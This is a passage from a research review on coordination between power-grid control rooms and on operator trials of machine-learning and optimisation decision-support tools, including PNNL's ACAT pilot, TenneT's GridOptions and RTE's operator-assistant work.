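In the earlier example, suppose Northern's operator sees the flow on Southern's line B fall from 700 to 670 megawatts. Southern's operator may be halfway through a planned reduction to 640, in which case Northern's operator should wait. Or a generator may be failing and the flow could soon rise again, in which case Northern's operator should prepare for trouble. The reading is the same in both cases, but Northern's operator could find out which it is with a short call to Southern.

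The two operators also have to agree on who has the authority to act, and when. If both respond to the overload at once, they may correct it twice and create a new problem elsewhere. They may also leave it uncorrected because each expects the other to act. Complete data could make this worse, because both would see the same overload and could reasonably assume the other was dealing with it.

Software could still replace some of the calls. Guttromson and colleagues found few tools for sharing what operators were doing, but they mention a western North American messaging system on which control rooms posted important events and actions. With a shared list of actions under way, operators would not have to repeat the same news to several neighbours. This would help most in an emergency, when, according to the expert interviews, calls increase steeply. But the sender of a posted message can't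 be sure anyone has read it, so urgent instructions would still need a conversation and a read-back.

Automation is already removing some routine calls. Svensson reports that Nordic grid companies have mainly used the telephone to activate one type of balancing reserve, and that they are automating this process. This should save time, which operators will need as trading periods shorten, but it may also mean that they less often learn, in passing, that a neighbour is having a difficult day. Nobody seems to have measured how much operators learn this way, so companies should find out before assuming that the calls served only to order power.

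### The 2011 Southwest outage and NERC's guideline

On 8 September 2011, an 11-minute disturbance cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). It began when Arizona Public Service lost a 500-kilovolt line. According to Power Magazine, the same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade, and a grid should withstand the loss of any single line. This time, the line's power shifted to other companies' networks and overloaded them. More lines and generators tripped, until the remaining path into San Diego carried too much power and an automatic scheme disconnected it.

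The official inquiry into the September 2011 blackout in the southwestern United States found that companies had not kept their next-day study models up to date with changes in neighbouring networks and could not see enough of those networks in real time, as summarised in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC release report on the September 2011 blackout* (2012). Some companies did not know what was happening even as customers phoned to complain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on massive Southwestern blackout faults human element* (2012).

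Salmon suggests that some apparent failures of SA may be failures of communication, because a person can correctly understand everything they have been told and still lack a fact they need. This explains part of what happened in 2011. But a phone call would probably have come too late to help in an 11-minute cascade. People already had the wrong expectations before the line tripped because their models were outdated, so the companies needed to exchange information the day before.

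NERC's 2017 guideline on situational awareness tells operators that they must be "on the same page" and suggests questions on six subjects:

- the grid's current status
- the steps people have already taken
- the work that others have in hand
- the consequences of that work for the operator's own tasks
- the consequences of the operator's own actions for other people
- the next step that others are planning

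Only the question about current status could be answered fully from the measurements. The others concern people's actions and plans, much like the calls PNNL studied. Before raising the flow on line A in the earlier example, Northern's operator should have asked how rerouting power would affect Southern.

The guideline also lists what each role should monitor. A TOP's operator should watch the company's own area and the relevant parts of neighbouring areas. An RC should coordinate with neighbouring RCs so that the worst single loss does not cause instability or a cascade. A power station and its TOP should measure voltage at the same point so they don't argue over two correct readings taken in different places.

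The guideline is voluntary and based on industry experience rather than a trial. It also does not explain how to check that two operators agree. A company could check this in a joint simulator exercise by asking operators in both control rooms the same question, such as which loss would cause the worst overload on their boundary, and comparing their answers.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 also led to criticism of coordination, although the final inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, blamed voltage control (Duman, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). In October 2026 Spain's competition regulator criticised the grid company Red Eléctrica for coordination failures (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The regulator wants Red Eléctrica to have more control over the power stations that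 restart the grid, and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. The following month, the European Commission asked Portugal to revise its blackout plan because it lacked detail on coordination with Spain (Cabrita-Mendes, 2026, *Bruxelas pede a Portugal para rever o seu plano para apagões ibéricos*). These criticisms are good reasons for joint exercises, but they don't show that Spanish and Portuguese operators had different pictures of the grid before it collapsed.

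### When neighbours' models disagree

None of these studies gave operators in two control rooms conflicting models and observed what they did, so the answer here is an inference.

Suppose Southern has taken a line out of service, but Northern's model still includes it. Northern's software calculates that if line A tripped, only 15% of its power would move to line B. That would load line B to 820 megawatts, or 91% of its limit, which is too low for the software to list the loss of line A as potentially harmful. Southern's software correctly gives 104%. Southern's operator phones Northern's operator and asks them to reduce the flow on line A.

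Northern's operator sees no warning on screen, and the change would cost money. Operators know that data from outside their own area are often poor, so each has reason to doubt the other's result. The RC can order a reduction, but its own model may produce a third figure, and a majority vote among the models would be a bad way to decide.

The operators would do better to compare inputs, such as the flows on both lines, the limit of line B and the positions of switches near the boundary. Here they would agree on everything except the line that is out of service, and Southern's operator could confirm its status. The company that owns a piece of equipment should generally have the best information about it. Until the operators find the difference, they should normally act on the result that shows the greater danger, since an unnecessary change in generation does far less harm than a cascade.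 Repeated false warnings could still cause the cry-wolf effect.

Disagreement can also reveal a fault. An RC's question about one contingency led a company to discover that half its contingency lists were off. Before the 2003 blackout, the state estimator at the Midwest's RC malfunctioned for several hours without anyone realising. Guttromson and colleagues suggest giving people more ways to share information about the grid so that they notice such inconsistencies. If every company used the same central model and results, they would disagree less but have fewer chances to catch an error.

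Sharing the description of the network has clearer benefits. *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (2025) recommends adding all such schemes, the Nordic equivalents of remedial action schemes, to a common Nordic grid model. Statnett, the Norwegian grid company, has hundreds of them, and missing documentation can make them hard to maintain. If a scheme in Northern's area would relieve line B after line A tripped, Southern's software could predict the result correctly only if its model included the scheme. If companies shared these descriptions but still ran their own calculations from their own measurements, they could detect a faulty meter or a disabled program by comparing results, although an error in the shared description would mislead them all.

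## What happened when machine-learning recommendations were tested in a simulated control room?

RTCA lists the losses that would violate a limit, but the operator has to work out the remedy. PNNL's prototype AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT) uses machine learning to recommend steps that would clear a violation, such as moving generation or cutting off customers.

PNNL tested ACAT with one engineer in its simulated control room. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives the trial-by-trial results. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter conference paper. Both describe the same pilot, so they count as one study.

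### How ACAT finds a remedy

The developers simulated one grid many times, with different amounts of load and generation. They ran contingency analysis on each case to find violations and how severe they were, then trained a neural network, a model that learns patterns from examples, on the cases and their violations.

When contingency analysis finds a new violation, a second program, the corrective-action algorithm, compares the present load and generation with known stable states of the grid. It works out, in repeated steps, how to move the grid to a state without the violation. The neural network checks whether the proposed changes would cause new violations. ACAT then displays the steps as text on a large monitor, and the operator can follow, change or ignore them.

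In the Seattle example, ACAT might find a stable state with similar demand in which a power station near Renton was producing more. It would then recommend raising that station's output, so that less power had to travel over lines 1 and 2.

ACAT was at an early stage, level 3 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness. Its developers had trained it only on losses of lines and transformers in one network with a fixed layout, whereas the layout of a working grid changes every time a crew takes a line out of service.

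### One engineer and seven scenarios

The participant was a power-systems research engineer with a PhD. He had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control room operation, but he was not a typical operator. Anderson and colleagues describe engineers as keener on new tools than operators are, so an operator might have trusted ACAT even less. But the participant had deployed state estimators and contingency analysis, and could probably judge a recommendation better than many operators.

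The pilot took place over three part-days, and the first included training. The engineer worked on the 118-bus test network, which he had not used before. He had one console that represented the live grid, another for trying out changes, and a paper operations manual. He played the RC, the balancing authority and the TOP's operator at once, which removed the phone calls that take up much of a real operator's time.

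The manual listed which actions he could take and how quickly. In one practice case, for example, losing a certain line would drop the voltage at a distant substation to 80% of normal, and the manual allowed 15 minutes to deal with this. An operator following the usual sequence would look for a nearby capacitor and find none, then ask the nearest power station to start a generator. If the voltage was still too low, the operator would cut off customers at that substation.

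The engineer solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT. Each trial lasted about ten minutes, and he never saw the same scenario twice in one day. He wore a chest harness that recorded his heartbeat, and filled in questionnaires on trust and workload after each trial. The researchers also calculated an action penalty, which rises with each switch operated and each megawatt of generation moved, so a lower score is better.

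| Scenario | First attempt | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Action penalty without | Action penalty with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost line, risk of voltage collapse | With ACAT | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Lost line, possible blackout | With ACAT | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |
| Lost line, overloads elsewhere | With ACAT | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Lost transformer, voltage collapse | With ACAT | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
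| Lost transformer, overloads | Without ACAT | 468, then 150 | 918 | 369, then 285 | 182 |
| High voltage in the north | Without ACAT | 591, then 194 | 0 | 2, then 1 | 1 |
| High voltage in the west | Not stated | 462, then 190 | 103 | 77, then 296 | 296 |

(Where a cell has two figures, he repeated the scenario without ACAT. The penalties are for the changes he made on the live console.)

### Speed and workload

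He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three. According to the conference paper, he was slightly faster on average without it, but that result depends on which trials are counted. With repeats excluded, he averaged 485 seconds without ACAT and 467 with it. The ACAT average includes a trial of zero seconds, in which he remembered the answer from earlier runs. With that scenario also excluded, he averaged 467 seconds without ACAT and 544 with it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

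The order of the trials makes the times even harder to interpret. In three of the four scenarios where ACAT seemed to slow him down, he had used it on his first attempt, when everything was unfamiliar. He said his later trials were quick because he had got to know the grid. Two scenarios do not fit this explanation. He dealt with the voltage collapse faster with ACAT even though he used it first, and he took 918 seconds to deal with the transformer overloads with ACAT even though he had solved them before. In that trial he spent extra time checking the recommendation.

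Heart rate variability, which tends to fall under mental load, suggested slightly more effort with ACAT. At the start of a trial, the standard deviation of the time between his heartbeats was usually 35 to 50 milliseconds. It fell between the third and fifth minutes in both conditions, and somewhat earlier with ACAT. Of the six scenarios with enough data, all the measures indicated a higher load with ACAT in three and a higher load without it in one. The results were mixed in the other two. The researchers suggest that he worked harder because he distrusted the advice and examined it critically. That is plausible, but the order of the trials could have had the same effect.

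His own workload ratings barely differed between the conditions. He also gave his performance the highest possible rating in every scenario, which was too generous. In the voltage-collapse scenario with ACAT, he found a solution on the study console that cleared every violation. On the live console he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the grid did not need it. The violations that remained were worse than in his trial without ACAT. In a control room, the next RTCA run should reveal such a mistake.

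### Why he disregarded the advice

On the trust questionnaire, the engineer rated from 1 to 5 whether ACAT was reliable, technically competent and understandable, whether he had faith in it, and whether he felt attached to it. His average ratings were between 1.7 and 2.3 for ACAT, and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the manual's procedures in the scenarios where he consistently preferred them. He clearly trusted the procedures more, though not strongly, and they were also new to him.

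The journal paper reports that ACAT scored lower on all five aspects in five of the seven scenarios. The conference paper says "five of the six scenarios", but "six" is probably a mistake, because the paper then describes two exceptions, which would make seven.

One of the exceptions was his first trial after the training, when he thought ACAT was about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures but had much less faith in it. Within a few trials, his opinion of its competence had fallen and his faith in it had risen slightly, and both then stayed low. This suggests that he considered the tool fairly and changed his mind because of its recommendations.

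The participant avoided using ACAT in many trials, with good reason. It identified places by bus number instead of substation name, so he had to translate each step. He told the researchers that interpreting its advice took longer than carrying out his own solution. ACAT also recommended raising generation too rarely and cutting off customers too often, while he solved the scenarios without cutting off anyone. It never suggested switching a line or starting an idle power station, which are common remedies.

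Wenskovitch and colleagues call this disuse, their term for rejecting an automated system's capabilities. Ignoring a tool that recommends cutting off customers unnecessarily is sound judgement, although the word "disuse" suggests a mistake. The participant also said he had not seen enough of ACAT to know how reliable it was. More training might have helped him judge that, but it would not have improved the recommendations. The researchers accept this, and advise developers to improve a tool's performance as well as explain its reasoning.

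They also argue that ACAT helped him in some scenarios even though he distrusted it. The best evidence comes from the scenario in which a lost line caused overloads elsewhere. His action penalty there was 13% lower with ACAT, although he used it on his first attempt, before he had practised the scenario. In the transformer scenario, the penalty fell from 369 to 182 with ACAT, but it also fell, to 285, when he repeated the scenario without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

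Practice can also make ACAT look worse than it is. In the western high-voltage scenario, his penalty rose from 77 on his first run without ACAT to 296 with it. But he also scored 296 when he repeated the scenario without ACAT, so the increase probably came from a change in his method rather than ACAT.

In the hardest scenario, the contingency analysis software failed to find a solution, and a blackout was possible. A recommendation might have been most valuable here, because the participant had only the manual and ACAT to rely on. He solved the problem with ACAT, but with a penalty 55% higher than when he later solved it without ACAT. He still trusted the manual much more than ACAT.

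With only one participant, the researchers could not separate the effects of ACAT from his habits, and the pilot does not show how operators in general would respond. It also provides little evidence about whether people would accept bad advice unchecked, because this participant seldom wanted to accept any advice. But one participant was enough to reveal usability faults, such as the display of bus numbers, that would slow down any operator.

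### The 2023 paper and its penalty scores

*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) describes the scoring method more fully and reports experiments with "operations engineering staff" on the same 118-bus network. The method needs two kinds of score because a contingency can have several good remedies, so researchers cannot simply mark an answer right or wrong.

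The system penalty measures how far voltages and flows are outside their limits. It is piecewise linear, so it rises in a straight line but can become steeper at certain points. The design draws on Weber's law, a finding in psychology that the smallest change a person can notice is roughly a fixed fraction of the starting amount. The action penalty measures the cost and risk of the operator's actions. It has a continuous part for adjustments such as moving generation, and a discrete part for actions such as operating a switch.

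In a simplified example with invented weights, a line scores 1 point for each percentage point of load between 100% and 110% of its limit, and 3 points for each percentage point above 110%. If the loss of a neighbouring line would load it to 115%, the system penalty is 10 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 25. Lowering one generator's output and raising another's scores half a point for each megawatt of change at each generator, and switching a line scores 20 points.

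| Plan | Continuous action penalty | Discrete action penalty | Line's load afterwards | System penalty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 100 MW between two generators | 100 | 0 | 98% | 0 |
| Move 20 MW and switch one line | 20 | 20 | 104% | 4 |

The second plan has a much lower action penalty, but it leaves the line overloaded. The action penalty is therefore useful only when comparing plans that solve the problem, or when considered alongside the system penalty.

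Anderson and colleagues report three main results:

- Participants reduced the system penalty in 85% of scenarios.
- A person with ACAT had a continuous action penalty equal to or lower than that of the person alone in 57% of scenarios.
- A person with ACAT had a lower continuous action penalty than ACAT alone in 83% of scenarios.

The first result shows that participants could usually improve the state of the grid, but it doesn't compare working with and without ACAT.

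### What is the 57 per cent worth?

In 57% of scenarios, the person using ACAT made changes to the grid that were no larger than those made by the person without it. In the other 43%, the person using ACAT made larger changes. This is very little evidence that ACAT helps, unless it comes from a large number of scenarios. If ACAT made no difference and there were no ties, the person using it would still make smaller changes about half the time by chance, and counting ties as successes raises that figure.

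The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or scenarios, but the percentages look like fractions of a very small sample. Four out of seven is 57%, five out of six is 83%, and six out of seven is just under 86%. The pilot had seven scenarios. In four of them, the engineer's action penalty on the study console was no higher with ACAT than without it, using his repeat runs where he made them.

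There are other signs of overlap. The pilot took its penalty scores from a manuscript by largely the same team, then under review at the journal that published the 2023 paper. PNNL's project page, *Black Lightning*, lists both the conference paper and the 2023 paper. The abstract also refers both to "participants" and to "the participant". The 2023 results may therefore be partly or wholly a new analysis of the pilot. The match does not prove this, because the pilot's published scores combine continuous and discrete actions. But until the number of participants is clear, it would be unwise to treat the 2023 paper as independent confirmation of the pilot.

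If the sample was seven scenarios, four successes would be no better than chance, since a fair coin gives four or more heads in seven tosses half the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 18% to 90%. Even that interval is too narrow if one person did all the trials, because his skill and habits affect every result.

The 83% also doesn't show that combining a person with ACAT adds anything, because someone who ignored ACAT completely would still beat it whenever their own solution needed smaller changes. The pilot's participant often did ignore it. To show a benefit, researchers would need to compare a person using ACAT with the person alone and ACAT alone in the same scenarios, record which recommendations the person followed, and check that the violations had gone.

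### Trials since 2023

In 2022 the PNNL team planned a larger study with several engineers. No North American laboratory appears to have published such a study by December 2026, although several have built newer tools for operators.

Some published tests evaluate only the model. PNNL (2023) describes a classifier that examined 124 events on the eastern US grid and judged whether a generator was malfunctioning. It was right 85% of the time, and many of its mistakes occurred during complicated disturbances. One of the researchers, Tianzhixi Yin, said that many operators "simply don't trust ML". This kind of test can show how often operators should expect an error, but not whether they would notice it.

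The newer assistants mostly use language models. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) designed eGridGPT to help operators interpret data and make decisions (NLR, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, which runs several kinds of analysis in response to questions in plain language. Huffman's *TAIGR* (2025) describes an Idaho National Laboratory programme of the same name that looks for the risks of using AI in grid management. These accounts describe tools and aims but don't report results from operators.

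At a 2026 panel summarised in Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, PNNL's Alexander Anderson described a newer design than ACAT, in which software agents follow the steps of the recognition-primed decision model. An agent looks for overloads and voltage violations, finds paths for moving power, checks what the generators can do and runs contingency analysis again on its own recommendation. ACAT used a neural network for that last check, whereas the new agents use ordinary power-flow software, whose results an operator can inspect. Khuhro works for a company that sells AI tools to grid operators, and his article reports no trial of PNNL's agents with operators.

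Such a trial may be coming, as PNNL (2026) announced in July that it would test AI tools from Amazon Web Services in its simulated control room, in scenarios that could include wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. These tools combine language models with explicit rules about how power flows, which should reduce invented answers. PNNL's *The Electricity Infrastructure Operations Center Marks 20 Years of Advancing Grid Innovation* (2026) adds that several national laboratories are considering a shared testbed. It also says that training courses bring experienced operators to the simulator, which could solve the pilot's problem of finding participants.

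PNNL has also developed better ways to record what operators do. In a current study of critical-thinking training, Fallon and colleagues plan to log which displays operators open after an event, and in what order, and compare this with an ideal sequence. They use two scores:

Content accuracy = steps in both sequences ÷ (steps in both + extra steps + missing steps)

Order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order ÷ number of shared steps

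Suppose the ideal sequence after a line trips is the alarm summary, the network diagram, the generation display and RTCA. An operator opens the alarm summary, the generation display, the network diagram and a weather map. Three steps are shared, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Two of the three shared steps can be matched in the right order, allowing for other steps in between, so order accuracy is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

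The content score treats the unnecessary weather map and the missing RTCA check as equally serious, which they are not, and experts may disagree about the ideal sequence. But the underlying log would be very useful in a trial of machine-learning advice. If operators opened RTCA after nearly every event when working alone, but after only half of them when a recommendation was on the screen, researchers would have direct evidence that the tool had changed how operators check the grid. They could then make some of the recommendations wrong to test whether the missing checks mattered.

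## What has been learned from AI tools built for working control rooms?

PNNL tried its recommendation tool on a simulated grid. TenneT, the Dutch grid company, has put a similar tool, GridOptions, in a working control room, where senior operators use it to plan for the next day. GridOptions deals with congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer would have to carry more power than its limit.

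### How GridOptions finds its options

GridOptions changes only the connections inside substations, whereas ACAT recommended moving generation or cutting off customers. Lines and transformers in a substation connect to metal bars called busbars. A switch called a coupler can join two busbars so that they act as one junction. Opening the coupler creates two junctions, which sends power along different routes through the surrounding grid. Changing these connections is much cheaper than paying a power station to change its output, but there are too many combinations for an operator to check by hand. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version that covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where many solar parks want to connect.

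The software uses a fast approximation to calculate the flows for every permitted arrangement at every time step of the day, with all equipment in service and after the loss of each single piece of equipment. It discards arrangements that would break a limit and favours those that would stay secure for many hours. It then links arrangements into day-long plans called strategies. A good strategy keeps the lines lightly loaded, requires little switching and leaves few couplers open. These aims conflict, as an invented example shows.

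| Strategy | Highest loading after a single loss | Switching actions | Most couplers open at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, all couplers closed | 112% | 0 | 0 |
| A, open two couplers in the morning | 97% | 2 | 2 |
| B, open three couplers and close one again later | 91% | 4 | 3 |

If one switching action counts as much as one percentage point of loading, strategy A has a total of 97 + 2 = 99 and strategy B has 91 + 4 = 95, so B is better because its total is lower. If an action counts as much as five points, the totals are 107 for A and 111 for B, so A is better. The software tries many such weights, groups similar strategies and keeps about 20 to 30. It then recalculates their flows with the more exact program that TenneT already uses in operations.

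TenneT calls GridOptions AI-based, but this version relies on flow calculations and optimisation. Viebahn and colleagues mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up. Experience with GridOptions can therefore show how operators use recommendations, but not how they cope with a trained model's errors.

The first deployment also shows operators fewer strategies than the software can produce. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it, and a new set every day could overwhelm them. TenneT therefore uses a shortlist, which it updates about once a month after going through new strategies with the operators. Only the flows are recalculated each day. In these calculations, simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

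A tool that generates its options by trying random weights can miss good strategies, including the best one. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026), which used TenneT's data, presents a method that is guaranteed to find every plan that no other plan beats on all the aims. The guarantee holds only for the arrangements the method considers and for a simplified model of the grid. The full list of plans may also be too long for an operator to read, so somebody would still have to choose a shortlist.

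### One use, from forecast to switches

The evening before, the operator opens GridOptions and chooses the day and the forecast version. The first table shows the default strategy hour by hour, with high loadings marked in yellow and red. In the invented example, the operator would see red around midday, then open a second table to find which line would reach 112% and which loss would cause it.

The operator then adds the other strategies to the first table. For each one, the loadings are evidence for it, and the switching and open couplers are evidence against it. Strategy A is simpler, but if the sun is stronger than forecast, it leaves a margin of only three percentage points, compared with nine for Strategy B. The operator picks one, checks its detailed loadings, and opens a drawing of each substation, in the same design as those in the EMS, to see which switches to change. GridOptions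 does not operate any switches, so the operator still has to arrange the switching.

### What the 2025 evaluation measured

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator filled in a questionnaire on trust and worked through 11 sub-tasks in the control room. The researchers later recorded three of the operators carrying out broader tasks, and these three also rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

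| Measure | Average score, 0 to 100 | Number of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69 | 8 |
| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every sub-task without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often, but nobody failed a sub-task. (The published standard deviation of 6.1 cannot describe the spread between operators. If four scored 100 and the average was 90, it would have to be at least 10.)

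The trust questionnaire mainly covered AI tools in general and whether the operators would accept them in daily work. The operators had little familiarity with such tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about their potential. The trust score of 69 is therefore weak evidence of how much they trusted a particular strategy. Judging whether 69 is too high or too low would also require knowing how often the tool's advice is good.

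The researchers chose two of the three operators in the second round because they had done very well in the first, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the ratings. The third had done less well but gave similar ratings, which is mildly reassuring. The workload score of zero, the lowest possible, is harder to interpret because the operators gave it after a few set tasks rather than after a stormy evening with many phone calls. Viebahn and colleagues accept that a more stressful situation might give a different result.

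In the recordings, operators followed the steps the designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to change. Skipping the drawings is reasonable with a fixed shortlist, but if TenneT began to offer new strategies every day, it could cause operators to miss a mistake.

The researchers point out that none of the tests included poor advice. An operator who weighed every strategy and one who took the first one that showed no red could both have scored 100 for task success. The study shows that operators can use the screens and mostly like them, but not whether they would catch a bad recommendation or plan better with GridOptions than without it.

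### An overload missing from the forecast

For *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Koster (2025) observed eight operators during ordinary work in TenneT's regional control room, covering the last four hours of one shift and the first four of the next, and spoke with four of them. The operators consulted GridOptions to compare its strategies with their own judgement. Koster did not count how often they did so or which they preferred.

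During one of these sessions, an operator noticed a line at 110% of its limit, although the forecast showed no congestion there. When the loading reached 120%, the operator tested two switching plans in the EMS, but neither solved the problem, and changing generation would have taken too long. The operator therefore isolated a section of the grid, which removed the overload but left the area unable to withstand another loss. Two producers then agreed to reduce their output. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared zero output but was producing 70 megawatts.

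Koster's account of the incident does not mention GridOptions. The tool could hardly have helped in advance, because it plans from the forecast, which lacked those 70 megawatts. Researchers could recreate this kind of error in a simulated exercise as a realistic test of how operators handle poor advice. They could leave a plant's output out of the forecast, so that a strategy looks secure but isn't, and see whether operators notice the mismatch with the live flows.

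Two later projects try to get more of the operators' knowledge into the software. One is a 2026 design by Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, based on two sessions in TenneT's control room. It would let an operator lock the arrangement of one substation and have the software search again around it. In an emergency, the operator could limit the search to one region and five minutes. The paper presents a prototype screen but no test of it.

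In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into rules for the software. This is a good way to remove advice that operators would reject, which was much of the trouble with ACAT, but it doesn't remove bad advice that they would accept.

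### RTE's case for one screen organised by task

The French grid company RTE's work on an AI assistant addresses clutter in the control room. Companies have added applications and screens as new needs arose, and operators have to work out how the information on them fits together. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) think operators could manage this with up to about ten applications, but that it cannot continue as the grid becomes more complex. They propose "hypervision", a single interface organised around tasks instead of alarms. Each task would show the problem, its priority, the time left, the possible actions and their expected effects. Operators could pause a task, reorder the list, add to it or pass work to a colleague.

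In one example, an operator starts work at 7:00. The forecast shows that an incident in area 1 at about 9:00 could cause overloads, but three remedies would still be available afterwards. An incident in area 2 at about 8:30 could also cause overloads. The only remedy there is preventive, and the operator has a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it.

An ordinary alarm list would show neither problem, because nothing has happened yet. A task list could put area 2 first and show the deadline. Area 1 can wait, and a new forecast at 8:00 may show that its problem has disappeared. The operator would still have to judge whether the forecast is reliable enough to act on, and whether the remedy would make area 1 less secure.

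The paper argues from psychology and experience in other industries and does not test an interface with operators. The study of AEMO's control room found that operators had to look back and forth between distant screens in an emergency, which supports the diagnosis but does not show that one screen would be better. A short task list could also reassure operators wrongly if the software missed a problem, as the silent alarm system did at FirstEnergy in 2003. Operators could add the missing task themselves, but only if they noticed the problem some other way. Marot and colleagues also warn that persuasive recommendations could lead to over-reliance and loss of skill, and want operators to keep solving problems by hand.

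### The attention budget

An assistant that interrupts too often would add to the alarm load. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition in which RTE and its partners therefore limited how often a software agent could call on the operator. Each agent ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps while the simulation disconnected lines at random times. When an agent was likely to fail, it was supposed to send an alarm naming one of three regions.

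Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which could hold at most three units and recovered at 1.5 units a day. An agent that had used up its budget had to wait 16 hours before it could send another alarm. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a blackout, to give an operator time for a study. An alarm less than 10 minutes or more than an hour ahead did not count. The score for a usable alarm was

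Alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((minutes of warning − 35) ÷ 25)²] × region factor

The region factor was 1 for the right region and 0.67 for a wrong one. A warning of 45 minutes in the right region therefore scored 84, and in the wrong region 56. A blackout without a usable alarm scored −200, and avoiding a blackout scored 100. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it reports fit only if the square is included.)

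| | Winning agent | Second-placed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a usable alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Share of time with less than one unit left | 1.5% | 10% |

Judging by the individual scores, only one of the nine usable alarms named the right region, which is no better than guessing. Most alarms were not followed by a blackout. The winning agent ran the grid for the equivalent of about 130 days at 0.63 alarms a day, which is roughly 80 alarms for eight blackouts. Some of the alarms without a blackout may have been sensible, because the agent could have been in trouble and then recovered. But an operator who dropped other work for each alarm might still have learned to ignore them.

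A further experiment suggests that better agents may be harder to supervise. A simple rule raised an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. It gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 monthly scenarios when the agent took no action, but in only 10 when the agent tried to solve problems. Adding a simulation of the next line loss raised these figures to 21 and 13. An agent that solves the easy problems fails mainly on difficult ones, which a simple rule is less likely to predict.

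All these results come from software running a simulated grid. Marot (2022), in *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations*, argues that operators will not trust an imperfect agent that only acts on its own, and that warnings of failure could build trust. The competition could not test this because no operator took part. The organisers chose the budget and the 35 minutes without measuring anyone's attention.

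A budget for a working control room would have to count every interruption, not just those from one agent. FirstEnergy's desk averaged 786 messages a day, so one more or less from an assistant would hardly matter. A strict limit could also block a vital warning. In one scenario, the second-placed agent sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and had no budget left for another. The budget therefore makes more sense as a training penalty to discourage needless alarms than as a limit in live use.

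### InteractiveAI and the AI4REALNET project

RTE and TenneT are partners in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. It began in October 2023 with a budget of about €4 million and is due to end in March 2027. Its interface, InteractiveAI, applies the hypervision idea. *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by Bessa, shows the interface with a live view of the network, a history of events, risk notifications and suggestions that the operator can adopt. AINETUS itself is the wider open-source platform, which connects the interface to a grid simulator, agents that propose actions and software that predicts when an agent will fail. LF Energy, a foundation for open-source energy software, says that in control centres the platform is meant to recommend ways to relieve congestion and explain them.

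In the project's framework paper, *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues want the software to give operators good advice and also help them learn, for example by showing them patterns and biases in their own decisions. Researchers would have to follow the same operators for months to test whether it does, since a single session could not show lasting learning.

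According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the European Commission's CORDIS summary of progress to September 2025, the project has defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios. Some indicators concern the software, such as how well it recovers from simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. The project also plans to measure people's workload, trust and user experience with InteractiveAI.

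The CORDIS summary reports progress in software. An agent trained to imitate good decisions did better than agents that learned by trial and error. The summary includes protocols for testing people, but neither it nor Bessa's presentation gives measurements from operators. The presentation scheduled the integration of the platform's parts at RTE for April 2026.

Once such measurements are available, if researchers compare two interfaces on all 62 indicators at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, they should expect about three to differ by chance even if the interfaces are equally good. They should therefore decide beforehand which few indicators matter most, and include whether operators reject a wrong recommendation.

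### Machine learning in North American control rooms

The machine-learning tools in use in North America mostly forecast conditions and leave people to decide what to do. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electricity load in Texas, uses machine learning to forecast how much energy batteries will hold and how much power large flexible loads will use. The forecasts cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day and the next week, and ERCOT updates them every hour.

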